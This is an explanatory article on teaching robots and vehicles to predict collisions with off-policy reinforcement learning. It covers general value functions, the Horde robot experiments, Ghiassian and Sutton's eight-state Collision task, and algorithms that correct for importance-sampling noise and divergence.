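# Learning to predict collisions from off-policy data

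## Why learning to avoid collisions usually requires collisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions, without a teacher to show it the right action in each situation. A robot or car that learns to avoid obstacles this way has to crash to find out what leads to a crash. In off-policy reinforcement learning, the vehicle learns what one way of driving would lead to while it drives in another way. Some researchers have proposed using this method to learn avoidance with fewer real collisions.

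A small wheeled robot might detect obstacles only through a switch behind its front bumper that closes on contact. Even if the robot also has a camera, its learning program initially has no basis for treating a picture of a nearby wall as more dangerous than a picture of an open doorway. It can learn that the wall is a warning only after the switch has closed a few times shortly after similar pictures. Until then, nothing in the robot's data favours turning over driving straight on, so the robot collides with obstacles.

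### The basic terms

The example for all the terms is a car that has to leave a parallel parking space without touching the car in front. It comes from *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021), the paper that makes the proposal.

The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. For example, the vehicle might be half a metre behind another car, with its wheels turned left, rolling at walking pace. An *action* is something the vehicle can do in that state, such as drive on or brake. After each action the vehicle receives a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened, such as −1 for touching the other car and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Part of a policy might be to brake nine times out of ten when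 the other car is within half a metre.

A reward scores only the present moment, and avoidance depends on what is coming. The learner therefore works with the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with the later ones scaled down:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a bump on the car's next step counts in full, and a bump ten steps after that counts for about a third as much. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return if the vehicle starts in that state and follows that policy. With the rewards above, a value near −1 means the car is about to hit its neighbour, and a value near 0 means contact is unlikely or far off. Value depends on both the state and the policy, so being half a metre from the next car is dangerous under a policy of driving on but harmless under a policy of braking.

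The vehicle has to estimate these values from experience. It could wait until each drive is over, check whether a bump came, and only then adjust its estimates for the states along the way. *Temporal-difference learning* makes an adjustment after every step:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γ V(S′) − V(S)]

V(S) is the estimate for the state the vehicle has just left, R is the reward it has just received, V(S′) is the estimate for the state it has just entered, and α is the step size, which sets how large each adjustment is. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of a commuter who expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the commuter is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25. The commuter can immediately revise the first estimate towards 50 minutes, without waiting to reach home. Updating one prediction from the next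 in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

### From the crash back to the warning

Under the update rule, a single crash lowers only the estimate for the position just before it, and the penalty takes repeated runs to reach earlier positions. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall through three positions, far, middle and near, one step apart. All estimates start at 0, the penalty for contact is −1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first run, the steps from far to middle and from middle to near change nothing, because there is no penalty yet and every estimate is still 0. The crash then moves the estimate for near to −0.5. On the second run, the estimate for middle falls to −0.225 when the robot reaches near, and the crash moves near to −0.75. The estimate for far first changes on the third run, to about −0.1. The correct values for a policy of driving straight on are −1 for near, −0.9 for middle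 and −0.81 for far, so the robot needs many more runs even with only three positions.

Prescott and Mayhew (1991) faced the same delay in *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning*, an early attempt to learn avoidance from a vehicle's own collisions. They point out that a collision penalty doesn't indicate when or how the robot went wrong in the moves leading up to the crash. They used a form of temporal-difference learning with a short memory of recent situations and actions, which passes the penalty back faster than the basic rule above.

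Prescott and Mayhew simulated their vehicle as a box 30 cm square in a walled world 5 m across. It sensed its surroundings through three distance readings, one straight ahead and one 60 degrees to either side. After a collision it backed up a little, turned and set off again. A penalty for collisions alone could have taught it to stand still or circle in a safe spot, so they added a reward for keeping up a good speed. Before training, the vehicle travelled about 0.9 m between collisions. After 50,000 training steps, it travelled 47.4 m between collisions, averaged over ten runs, and moved more than twice as fast. The paper gives no count of the collisions during training, and there was little reason to keep one in a simulation.

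The number of collisions matters on real hardware. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a small drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor settings, over about 40 hours of flight. This was practical because the drone's protective hull was cheap and easy to replace. They used supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and labelled images from early in each flight as safe to fly on and images from just before impact as unsafe. In a corridor that was not in the training data, the trained drone flew 115 m between collisions on average, against 96 m for people steering it by the same camera picture. At a corner with glass doors, the drone flew 28 m, against 84 m for people. Crash data on this scale can teach avoidance, but few people would accept collecting it this way with their cars.

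Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* that to learn avoidance, "the robot must experience collisions at training time". They reasoned that a robot can learn the outcome of an action only by carrying it out, and the actions that matter most here are those that end in a crash. They called this a quandary and proposed to ease it by having the robot collide at low speed until its predictions are reliable enough for it to go faster.

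Learning to avoid collisions does not always require real ones. *Move, don't think* (2026), a paper on avoidance with proximity sensors, lists several alternatives and their drawbacks. A hand-built controller needs careful tuning. A program can imitate expert drivers, but expert demonstrations can be expensive. They also lack examples of collisions, as Gandhi and his co-authors noted, because people do not fly drones into obstacles they can avoid. Reinforcement learning in a simulator does not put hardware at risk, but the simulator must match the real world closely. On real data, according to *Move, don't think*, training from start to finish can take an "intractable number of trial-and-error training steps".

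### The off-policy proposal

So far, the vehicle has either learned about the way it was driving or had to crash to learn about another way. Off-policy learning lets it drive one way while learning about another. The *behaviour policy* drives the vehicle and gathers the data. In the parking space, it might be a cautious driver who nearly always stops short. The *target policy* is the one whose consequences the learner predicts, such as "keep driving forward". Learning is *on-policy* when the two policies are the same, as when the cautious driver learns how often cautious driving ends in a bump, and *off-policy* when they differ, as when the cautious driver learns what would have happened by driving on.

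The distinction matters for collisions because a robot that drives well collects poor data about crashing. If a robot always brakes half a metre from a wall and learns on-policy, it will correctly predict that it is safe at that distance. But that prediction assumes the robot will brake, so it gives the robot no reason to brake. The robot needs to predict what would happen if it kept driving forward, a policy it should not follow. To learn that on-policy, it would have to drive into the wall repeatedly.

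The three positions in front of the wall show how a robot could learn from fewer crashes. Suppose one crash has lowered the estimate for near to −0.5. On the next run, the robot drives from middle to near and then turns away. It can still lower its estimate for middle under the target policy "drive straight on", because it drove straight from middle to near. The turn gives no evidence about driving on from near, so an off-policy learner leaves that estimate unchanged. A near miss can therefore replace a crash in updating the estimate for middle, but the estimate for near can improve only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes the last step into the wall.

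In *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018), Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues described a robot that drives towards a wall but mostly retreats before it gets there. They wrote that off-policy training makes it possible to learn about dangerous situations "without needing to frequently encounter these situations". Three years later, Ghiassian and Sutton wrote more cautiously that if problems such as leaving a parking space can be treated as off-policy, solutions "can potentially be learned with fewer collisions".

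That sentence is a conjecture, qualified by "if" and "potentially", and the paper's experiment does not measure any reduction in collisions. Ghiassian and Sutton generated 50 runs of 20,000 steps each on a small idealised task, an eight-state track with an obstacle at the end, and gave the same runs, and therefore the same collisions, to eleven off-policy algorithms. This comparison can show which algorithm learns best from a given set of collisions, which they said was its purpose. To show that off-policy learning needs fewer collisions than on-policy learning, they would have had to run an on-policy learner as well, bring both to the same accuracy and count the collisions each had used.

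Later work from the same group stayed focused on which algorithm is best. *Off-Policy Prediction Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2024) compared eleven algorithms on the same track and two other small tasks, measuring how fast they learned, how much error remained and how much tuning they needed. In his doctoral thesis, also titled *Online Off-policy Prediction*, Ghiassian (2022) acknowledged a gap between the theory of off-policy learning and its practical use. He wrote that most of the recent work had gone into guaranteeing that the algorithms remain stable.

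### Three meanings of "fewer crashes"

"Fewer crashes" can mean fewer during training, fewer after training, or fewer severe ones. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim about collisions is hard to judge without knowing which measure it uses.

Gandhi and his co-authors reduced crashes after training by allowing a great many during it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length treatment of the field, rules this out for real systems, where a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly is "not acceptable". Repeated crashes are acceptable in simulation, and current practice makes use of them. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with a reward of −10 for each collision and +10 for reaching the goal. Researchers usually restart the robot elsewhere after its first collision. Wang,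 Zhang and colleagues let it continue from the same spot, so that it could retry the difficult passage, and restarted it only after a set number of collisions. With a limit of two, the share of test drives in an unfamiliar environment that reached the goal without a collision or a timeout rose from 74% to 80%. Their learning algorithm was off-policy, so off-policy learning evidently does not in itself keep collisions during training low. The number of collisions depends on how the vehicle behaves while it gathers the data.

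A method can make crashes during training less severe without improving the final performance. Kahn and colleagues tested their cautious method on a radio-controlled car about a tenth the size of a real one. During training, it had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second than a version that did not use uncertainty estimates. After training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. Each version had only two training runs of about 15 minutes, so the 13% difference is tentative evidence at best. Still, a count of collisions alone can mislead, because ten taps against a skirting board may be preferable to one crash at full speed.

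A low collision count during training can also be a bad sign. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), severe penalties early in training can make a learner so cautious that it stops exploring. Like Prescott and Mayhew's stationary vehicle, it then has no collisions but learns nothing. A collision count therefore needs to be reported with another measure, such as the distance driven or the share of trips completed.

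Ghiassian and Sutton's proposal concerns the number of collisions during training. It does not address their severity, since the task gives every collision the same reward, whatever the speed. It also would not necessarily reduce crashes after training, because the learner only predicts what driving forward would lead to. Even with an excellent prediction, a car will hit the car in front unless something makes it brake.

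## Collision prediction as a question about a chosen way of driving

Whether a car will crash depends on what the driver does next, so the question has a definite answer only for a chosen way of driving. For example, we can ask how soon the car would hit something if it kept going forward. Researchers express such questions as *general value functions*, which extend the value function from reward to any signal the machine can measure.

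A general value function has three parts. The target policy, π, is the way of driving that the prediction is about. The signal, C, is the number added up over time, such as 1 when the bumper closes and 0 otherwise. The discount, γ, sets how far ahead the prediction extends, and it can differ from state to state. Setting γ to 0 in a state ends the prediction there, although the robot keeps going. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a racer whose spouse may care only about when the racer gets home for dinner, so the spouse's prediction can end at that moment.

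Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, write the sum as

G(t) = C(t+1) + γ(t+1) C(t+2) + γ(t+1) γ(t+2) C(t+3) + …

The general value function is the expected value of this sum when the vehicle starts in state s and follows π:

V(s) = E[ G(t) | S(t) = s, actions follow π ]

E stands for the average over everything that could happen from there. If the signal is the reward and γ is constant, this is the ordinary value of a state.

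The formula fixes only the vehicle's own actions, while other cars and pedestrians react as they do in the data. In *Perception as prediction using general value functions in autonomous driving applications*, Graves, Rezaee and Scheideman (2020) consider this an advantage for driving, because the learner can predict the effects of other road users' behaviour without a separate model of how they decide.

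### Two safety questions on a real robot

Horde is an architecture for learning many general value functions at once from a single robot's experience. Each learner, called a demon, has its own target policy, signal and discount, and learns from whatever the robot is doing. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

Sutton and colleagues used a three-wheeled robot, the Critterbot, which had a ring of proximity sensors and was sturdy enough to drive into walls for hours. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to hit an obstacle under a target policy of always driving forward. The signal was 1 on every step, and γ was 1 until the front infrared sensor's reading passed a threshold, where it dropped to 0. The sum of the signals was then the number of steps until the robot got that close. The learning was off-policy because the robot actually cycled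 between driving forward, reversing and resting. In each of the three ranges of sensor readings plotted, the prediction came to match the number of 30-millisecond steps the robot actually took.

The question ended at a sensor reading, so the demon could in principle learn the answer without the robot ever touching the wall. This works only if the designer already knows which reading indicates danger. On a machine like the Kobuki, a small wheeled robot with a bumper, the obvious signal is the contact itself, so the data must include some contacts.

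Another demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop. Its target policy was always to stop, and it predicted the time until a wheel had nearly stopped turning. The experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air and then to a wooden floor, and the prediction adjusted each time. With both predictions, a robot could brake as soon as the predicted time to the obstacle fell to the predicted time it needed to stop. Sutton and colleagues suggested combining the predictions to adjust the robot's driving but did not test this.

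Horde also gives a rough idea of how much experience off-policy learning can save when a robot has many things to learn at once. Eight demons each learned a policy for maximising a different sensor reading while the robot spun about at random for 100,000 steps. When the robot instead followed a single demon's policy as that demon learned it, the demon reached similar competence in about 25,000 steps. Eight such runs in a row would take 200,000 steps, so learning in parallel halved the total. A single demon, though, needed up to four times as many steps with random data as it did when practising its policy directly. The saving came from sharing the data and would grow with the number of demons, though none of the eight tasks involved collisions.

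### Reading a discounted collision value

A count of steps to contact is easy to read, but it breaks down when contact may never come. If there is an even chance that the road ahead is clear for good, the expected number of steps is infinite, however close the obstacle might be. A common alternative is to make the signal 1 on the step that brings contact and 0 on all others, with a constant discount until contact and 0 afterwards. The value is then

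V(s) = E[ γ^K ]

where K is the number of steps the robot takes before the one that ends in contact. If contact never comes, the term is 0. The value lies between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability.

With γ = 0.97 and ten steps a second, a value of 0.5 can mean that a collision is certain in about 23 steps, or 2.3 seconds, since 0.97²³ is about 0.5. It can also mean a 50% chance of a collision on the next step. An 80% chance of a collision in 1.5 seconds gives nearly the same value. The table shows the first two readings, which are the extremes, for several values.

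| Value (γ = 0.97, ten steps a second) | If a collision is certain, it comes in | If it would come at once, its chance is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.3 seconds | 90% |
| 0.74 | 1.0 seconds | 74% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 seconds | 50% |
| 0.20 | 5.3 seconds | 20% |
| 0.05 | 9.8 seconds | 5% |

The value can be interpreted as a probability. Sutton and colleagues point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step. A value of 0.5 therefore means an even chance that the collision comes before a random deadline. The deadline has a 3% chance of arriving at each step, so it arrives after about 33 steps on average. The same calculation, 1/(1 − γ), gives the approximate time scale of any constant discount. *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (2014), a study of a robot arm under a person's control, used a discount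 of 0.92 at 20 steps a second and described this as looking about 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead.

An undiscounted probability over a fixed horizon does not mix likelihood with nearness in this way. The learner predicts the chance of contact within, say, the next 30 steps. The certain collision in 2.3 seconds then scores 1, and the even chance of an immediate one scores 0.5. To learn this step by step, the learner needs a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining:

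P(h, s) = E[ 1 if the next step brings contact, otherwise P(h − 1, s′) ], with P(0, s) = 0

Here h is the number of steps left, s′ is the next state, and the actions again follow π. This version requires 30 linked predictions, while the discounted version requires one. The result also has its own limitation, because a certain crash in 0.1 seconds and one in 2.9 seconds both score 1, while one in 3.1 seconds scores 0.

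Learning the same prediction with two discounts separates the two cases with less computation. With γ = 0.9, the even chance of an immediate crash still has a value of 0.5, but the value of the certain crash in 2.3 seconds drops to about 0.09.

### What happens once the robot acts on the forecast

Suppose a robot brakes near a wall whenever its estimate of the collision risk there exceeds 0.4. If the estimate is on-policy, it describes the risk under the robot's own driving, including the braking. After a few crashes the estimate is 0.8, so the robot starts braking and stops crashing. If each safe approach then lowers the estimate by a tenth of its value, it falls below 0.4 after seven approaches, and the robot stops braking and hits the wall again. The learner has made no mistake, because the risk under the robot's actual driving had gone down, but only because of the braking that the estimate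 triggered.

A forecast of whether the robot would collide if it went forward does not have this problem in principle. The wall is still there while the robot turns away from it, so the correct forecast stays the same. An off-policy learner also does not update its estimate on steps when the robot turns or brakes.

Only experiments can show whether a learned estimate stays as stable as the correct answer, and the best direct test gave a poor result. In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) had a robot arm sweep a rod between two walls. The arm reversed whenever the rod touched a wall or the predicted contact passed a threshold. In an earlier study with a similar task, learning had to stop before each trial because the predictions faded once they had helped people avoid the walls. Parker and his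 co-authors expected off-policy learning to solve this problem. They gave the arm two general value functions, one for moving left and one for moving right, and each learned only while the arm moved in the matching direction.

The off-policy predictions also faded over repeated sweeps. They fell below the threshold, the arm went a little further each time, and eventually it touched the wall. The off-policy learner made fewer contacts than the basic temporal-difference rule but more than a version of that rule with a memory of recent states. Parker and colleagues attributed this partly to data, since each of the two predictions learned from fewer steps. They also suspected play in the motors, inertia and imperfect timing. Inertia could cause errors if, for example, the program logged the arm as still moving right when it was already slowing for its turn, since those steps would wrongly count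 as evidence that moving right is safe. The off-policy learner also used twice the step size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning off-policy. It does show that predictions can fade even when they are about a chosen way of moving.

Parker and colleagues got better results by changing which prediction triggered the arm's reversal. They had divided the arm's range into small bins, and they now used the prediction for a position two bins ahead. The arm rarely visited those positions any more, so new data did not overwrite the predictions for them. Under automatic control, the arm touched each wall once and then made no further contact. When a person steered by sound alone, one contact still occurred even with a look-ahead of four bins, and only one person took part.

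Some forgetting is desirable, as Parker and colleagues also note. If someone moves the wall back, the warning should go away. But a robot that always turns before the old position can't find out that the wall has moved, whichever kind of learning it uses. It has to go forward now and then, at the risk of a collision if the wall is still there.

The same distinction separates these forecasts from collision anticipation with dashcams. A dashcam program typically learns from recorded clips, some of which end in a crash, and estimates at each moment whether a crash is coming. The outcome in each clip depends on what the recorded driver did. If a driver brakes hard and stops just short of a lorry, the clip shows no collision, and the program learns that the scene was safe unless labellers count near misses as positive examples. The resulting forecast suits a passenger who wants to know whether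 the driver is about to crash. It is less useful for deciding whether to brake, because it already accounts for the braking that drivers usually do in such scenes. A program also can't easily learn to predict collisions for a chosen way of driving from video alone, because off-policy learning requires a record of the driver's action at each step.

### Triggering a fixed response

The simplest way to act on a prediction is to attach a fixed response to it. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this Pavlovian control, after Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates when food reaches its mouth, and once it has learned that a bell comes before food, it salivates at the bell. The response is the same but comes earlier. A robot can likewise take a fixed action either when an event happens or when its prediction of the event rises above a threshold.

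Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton tried this on a robot in *Prediction Driven Behavior* (2014), a paper for AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* workshop. The robot had few sensors and, without predictions, could react to a collision only after it happened. It learned to predict the collision and responded beforehand, which reduced the strain on its motors. The robot arm study of 2014 used the same rule to warn a person, who felt a vibration when the predicted load on the shoulder motor passed a threshold.

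The robot does not have to learn what to do, so it needs no reward and no trial and error over actions. The designer must supply the response and the threshold. According to Pilarski and colleagues, the best threshold depends on the prediction's time scale, its accuracy and how much warning the response needs. The table above shows why a single threshold is hard to choose. A robot that needs one second to stop could brake at 0.74 and stop in time for a wall it would otherwise be certain to hit. But with that threshold, it would not brake for a 70% chance of hitting something on the next step. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.2 to catch less likely dangers, the robot will also brake for a wall more than five seconds away. Designers have to make the same choice for safety critics, which estimate the risk of each action before the robot takes it.

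### Feeding the prediction to a driving policy

A designer can also let a driving policy learn how to respond to the predictions. Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) did this for lane keeping in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*. Their target policy roughly repeated the last steering and speed command. The signals they predicted included the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the vehicle and the road. The predictions therefore estimated how far off course the vehicle would be if it changed nothing.

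Hassanzadeh, Graves and their co-authors explain the choice of target policy with a thought experiment. If the predictions were about the driving policy itself, and that policy became perfect, the vehicle would always stay in the centre. Every predicted deviation would then be zero, and the predictions would be useless for steering. This is the extreme case of the fading risk estimate described earlier.

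A neural network turned two camera images, the current speed and the last action into eight predictions, with discounts ranging from 0 to 0.97. The driving policy received these predictions and a few simple readings, such as the last action, but not the images.

The researchers trained on 34 tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, with all other cars removed, and tested on six others. No learned policy completed three of the six test tracks. On the other three, the policy with predictions at several time scales was the best learned policy and came close to a conventional steering controller. It beat a policy that learned directly from images and, on many of the test roads, one that also received the exact lane position and road angle. It was the only learned policy to match the conventional controller's smoothness. Versions with a single discount started well and then deteriorated.

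The real-world test used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on 76 cm wide lanes that the researchers taped onto carpet. They recorded 40 hours of driving, about 1.5 million images, while a program steered the robot on a random path in and around the lane. All learning took place afterwards, using these recordings. On a test track shaped like a rounded rectangle, the policy with predictions averaged 0.32 metres per second, while a policy trained on the same images without predictions averaged 0.18. In the clockwise direction, the policy without predictions failed immediately. It sometimes left the lane altogether, and someone had to stop the robot to prevent a collision.

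At a target speed of 0.4 metres per second, the robot with predictions also stayed closer to the centre of the rectangular track than a conventional controller that used a laser scanner and a map. Its average deviation was about 5 cm, compared with about 20 cm for the controller. The conventional controller was hard to tune at this speed, and the gap narrowed at 0.25 metres per second. Damage to the lane markings made almost no difference on the rectangular track, but on the most complex track it raised the average deviation of the policy with predictions from about 8 cm to 12 cm.

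These results are good evidence that predictions of this kind are useful inputs to a driving policy. They are weaker evidence for the thought experiment, because Graves and colleagues never trained a version whose predictions were about the driving policy itself. They also provide little evidence about collisions. Every step of the recordings included a lane position to learn from, so the robot could collect all the data it needed by wandering near the lane, whereas 40 hours of careful driving might include no bumper contact at all.

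## Learning the prediction from data gathered by another policy

A careful driver's data contain few examples of what happens when a driver keeps going forward. To learn about driving forward from such data, a program has to give extra weight to the moments when the driver went forward and ignore those when the driver turned away. The extra weight makes learning noisier, and if the program also bootstraps, its estimates can grow without limit. Researchers have proposed many algorithms to address these two problems, including the eleven that Ghiassian and Sutton compared on their collision track.

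### The Collision task

In the Collision task, a vehicle moves along a track of eight states towards an obstacle. Each episode starts in one of the first four states, chosen with equal probability. In those states the vehicle can only go forward, which takes it one state further. In states 5 to 8 it can go forward or turn away. Turning away ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going forward from state 8 causes a crash, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. Every other step has a reward of 0, and the discount is 0.9. The crash can have a positive reward because the reward is only a signal to predict, and nothing is trained to maximise it.

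The target policy always goes forward, so a crash is certain and the value of state s is 0.9^(8 − s). The behaviour policy goes forward or turns away with equal probability wherever it has the choice, so a vehicle that reaches state 5 crashes one time in 16.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value if the vehicle always goes forward | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
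| Value under the behaviour policy | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

An on-policy learner would arrive at the lower row from the same drives.

A program could easily store a separate estimate for each of eight states. A real robot meets far too many situations for that, so Ghiassian and Sutton imitated its limited sensors. They described each state by six binary features, three of them 1 and three of them 0, in a random pattern. The estimate for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

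v̂(s) = w · x(s)

Here x(s) is the list of six features and w is a list of six weights that the program learns, so the estimate is the sum of the three weights whose features are 1. This is *linear function approximation*. States share features, so changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Six weights generally can't reproduce eight values exactly, and even the best weights leave an error of about 0.05.

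### Reweighting the data

The *importance sampling ratio* compares how likely the two policies were to take the action that the vehicle actually took:

ρ = π(A|S) / b(A|S)

π(A|S) is the target policy's probability of action A in state S, and b(A|S) is the behaviour policy's. In the first four states of the track both are 1, so the ratio is 1. In the last four, going forward has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and turning away has a ratio of 0/0.5 = 0.

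State 8 shows why this works. Half the vehicles that reach it crash and half turn away, so the plain average of the outcomes is 0.5. If each crash counts double and each turn counts as 0, the average is 1, the correct value for always going forward.

The ratio can only rescale what the data contain, so the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take, a requirement called the *coverage* condition. The program must also know the behaviour policy's probabilities. A robot can log them as it chooses its actions, but a human driver can't supply them.

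The ratio enters the learning rule along with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the features of recently visited states. The trace lets a single crash adjust the estimates for several earlier states at once. Off-policy TD(λ), the simplest of the eleven algorithms, makes three calculations after every step:

δ = R + γ v̂(S′) − v̂(S)

z ← ρ (γ λ z + x)

w ← w + α δ z

The error δ is the difference between the old estimate and the new information, z is the trace, and x holds the features of the state the vehicle has just left. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how long states stay in the trace. With λ = 0, each step adjusts only the estimate for the state just left, and the program relies fully on bootstrapping. With λ = 1, a crash adjusts the estimates for all the states on the way to it.

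To see the size of these adjustments, suppose each state has its own weight, all the weights are 0, and λ is 1. In an episode that ends in a crash, the trace for state 5 becomes 2 when the vehicle goes forward from there. Each further step forward multiplies the trace by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it grows to 3.6 in state 6, 6.48 in state 7 and 11.66 in state 8. The crash then produces an error of 1, and the estimate for state 5 rises by 11.66 times the step size α. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 1.17, far above the correct 0.729.

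The average adjustment is still correct. Of every 16 vehicles that reach state 5, 15 turn away and leave its estimate at 0, so the average is 11.66 divided by 16, or 0.729. Most individual adjustments are zero, though, and the rare nonzero one is large. A small step size keeps a single crash from raising the estimate too far, but it also slows learning.

Turning away has a ratio of 0, which sets the whole trace to 0. That step changes no weights, and later events can't affect the estimates for the states before the turn. Adjustments made earlier in the episode remain, so the program can still learn from a near miss.

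These properties depend on where the ratio goes in the formula. In Off-policy TD(λ) it multiplies the whole error. Only the new information, R + γ v̂(S′), needs reweighting, since the old estimate doesn't depend on the action that follows it, but reweighting both reduces noise. Suppose the estimate for state 8 is already correct at 1. If the ratio multiplies the whole error, a crash gives 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and a turn also gives 0, so the estimate doesn't change. If the ratio multiplies only the new information, a crash gives 2 − 1 = +1 and a turn gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the estimate is right on average but moves at every visit.

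*Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Methods* (Graves and Ghiassian, 2022) compared the two versions for ten algorithms on the Collision task, with λ set to 0. Multiplying the whole error gave better results for all ten and made it easier to find a good step size.

### How the estimates can grow without limit

Large ratios slow learning, but because the updates are correct on average, learning eventually succeeds if the steps are small enough. Divergence is a more basic problem, because smaller steps don't prevent it. Ghiassian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the estimates can go to infinity when a program combines off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation.

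Ghiassian and Sutton explain this with two states that share one weight, w. The estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. There is no discounting and the reward is always 0, so the correct value of both states is 0. If w starts at 10, the estimates are 10 and 20. When the vehicle moves from the first state to the second, the error is 20 − 10 = 10, and a step size of 0.5 raises w to 15. This update moves the first estimate toward the old value of the second, but it also raises the second to 30. The next move from the first state to the second raises w to 22.5, and w keeps growing by half each time this move is repeated.

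On-policy data would prevent this, because the vehicle would also have to continue from the second state. Suppose that going forward from there ends the drive without a reward. The error is then 0 − 2w, and the second state's feature is 2, so the weight falls by 4αw. This is four times the rise of αw from the first state, so the weight shrinks towards 0.

Now suppose the behaviour policy goes forward from the first state only one time in ten and otherwise turns away, which ends the drive. The ratio for going forward is 10, so the average rise per drive is still αw. But the vehicle reaches the second state on only one drive in ten, so the average fall is 0.4αw and the weight grows. The ratio corrects for how often the vehicle takes an action in a given state, but not for how rarely it reaches later states.

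All three ingredients are necessary here. With a separate weight for each state, the first estimate would rise to 20 and stop. Without bootstrapping, the program would adjust towards the actual outcome of 0, which does not change with the weight. With on-policy data, the vehicle would visit the second state often enough to correct its estimate.

Collision prediction combines off-policy data, function approximation and bootstrapping, which together can cause divergence. A cautious vehicle often visits states far from the wall and rarely visits those close to it, and its sensor readings may be similar in both. Off-policy TD(λ) has no guarantee against divergence, but it performed well on the Collision task with a suitable step size.

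### Remedies for divergence

*Gradient-TD* methods, five of the eleven algorithms, correct for the effect that changing the weights has on the next state's estimate. Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves the old estimate towards the new information as if the new information were fixed, but in the example both depend on the same weight, so the update changes both. Researchers call the ordinary rule a *semi-gradient* update because it follows only part of the slope of the error.

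Gradient-TD methods reduce, step by step, a measure of how inconsistent the value estimates are with each other. For correct values, the average error δ under the target policy is 0 in every state. Six weights usually can't make it 0 in all eight states, so the measure, called the *projected Bellman error*, includes only the part of the error that the features can represent.

Its slope contains a product of two averages over what happens next. To estimate the product fairly from single steps, the program would need two independent outcomes from the same state, and a moving vehicle gets only one. Gradient-TD methods get around this by learning a second list of weights, here called u, that predicts the average error from the features. With λ = 0, the updates of the method called GTD are:

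u ← u + β [ρ δ x − (u · x) x]

w ← w + α ρ [δ x − γ (u · x) x′]

Here β is a second step size, x′ holds the next state's features, and the last term is the correction. In the two-state example with one forward move in ten, the ordinary update increases the weight by 0.6αw per drive on average. The second weight settles at about 0.43w, and the correction subtracts about 0.86αw, so the weight shrinks.

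This method adds a second step size to tune and often learns more slowly. Other methods in the family try to reduce these drawbacks. HTD becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning when the two policies are the same. TDRC keeps the second set of weights small and has a standard setting for the second step size. GTD2 and Proximal GTD2 use different estimates of the slope.

*Emphatic-TD* methods keep the ordinary update and a single list of weights, but change how much each step counts. They use a *follow-on trace*, F, which keeps track of how much the states further along matter to the estimates before them:

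F ← γ ρ F + 1

The ratio here is the one for the previous action. With λ = 0, the program multiplies each update by F. In the two-state example, F is 1 in the first state and 10 + 1 = 11 in the second. The vehicle still reaches the second state on only one drive in ten, but each update there is now eleven times as large. The average fall in the weight becomes 4.4αw, which exceeds the rise of αw, so the weight goes to 0 as it should.

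The same mechanism makes the follow-on trace F large on the Collision task. For a vehicle that starts in state 4 and never turns, F grows from 1 to 1.9, 4.42, 8.96 and then 17.12 in state 8. F multiplies ratios together even when λ is 0, which can bring back the noise that a low λ would otherwise avoid. A variant, Emphatic TD(λ, β), replaces γ in the formula with a separate number, β, that can limit this growth.

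### Remedies for large ratios

Vtrace, Tree Backup and ABTD address the noise and do not guarantee convergence. They limit the ratios in the trace or avoid them. To compare them with Off-policy TD(λ), it helps to write the same algorithm in an equivalent form, with the current ratio in the weight update and the previous one in the trace:

z ← γ λ ρ z + x

w ← w + α ρ δ z

Vtrace caps the ratio in the trace at 1. Tree Backup replaces the ratio with the target policy's probability of the previous action. ABTD uses that probability multiplied by an adjustable factor. The current ratio remains in the weight update, so turning away still doesn't change the weights.

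On the Collision task, all three algorithms are equivalent at their best settings. Vtrace caps the importance sampling ratio of 2 at 1, which is also the target policy's probability of going forward. In the crashing episode, the trace for state 5 then shrinks from 1 to 0.729 instead of growing, and the crash raises the estimate by 2 × 0.729 = 1.46 times the step size, compared with 11.66 times for Off-policy TD(λ).

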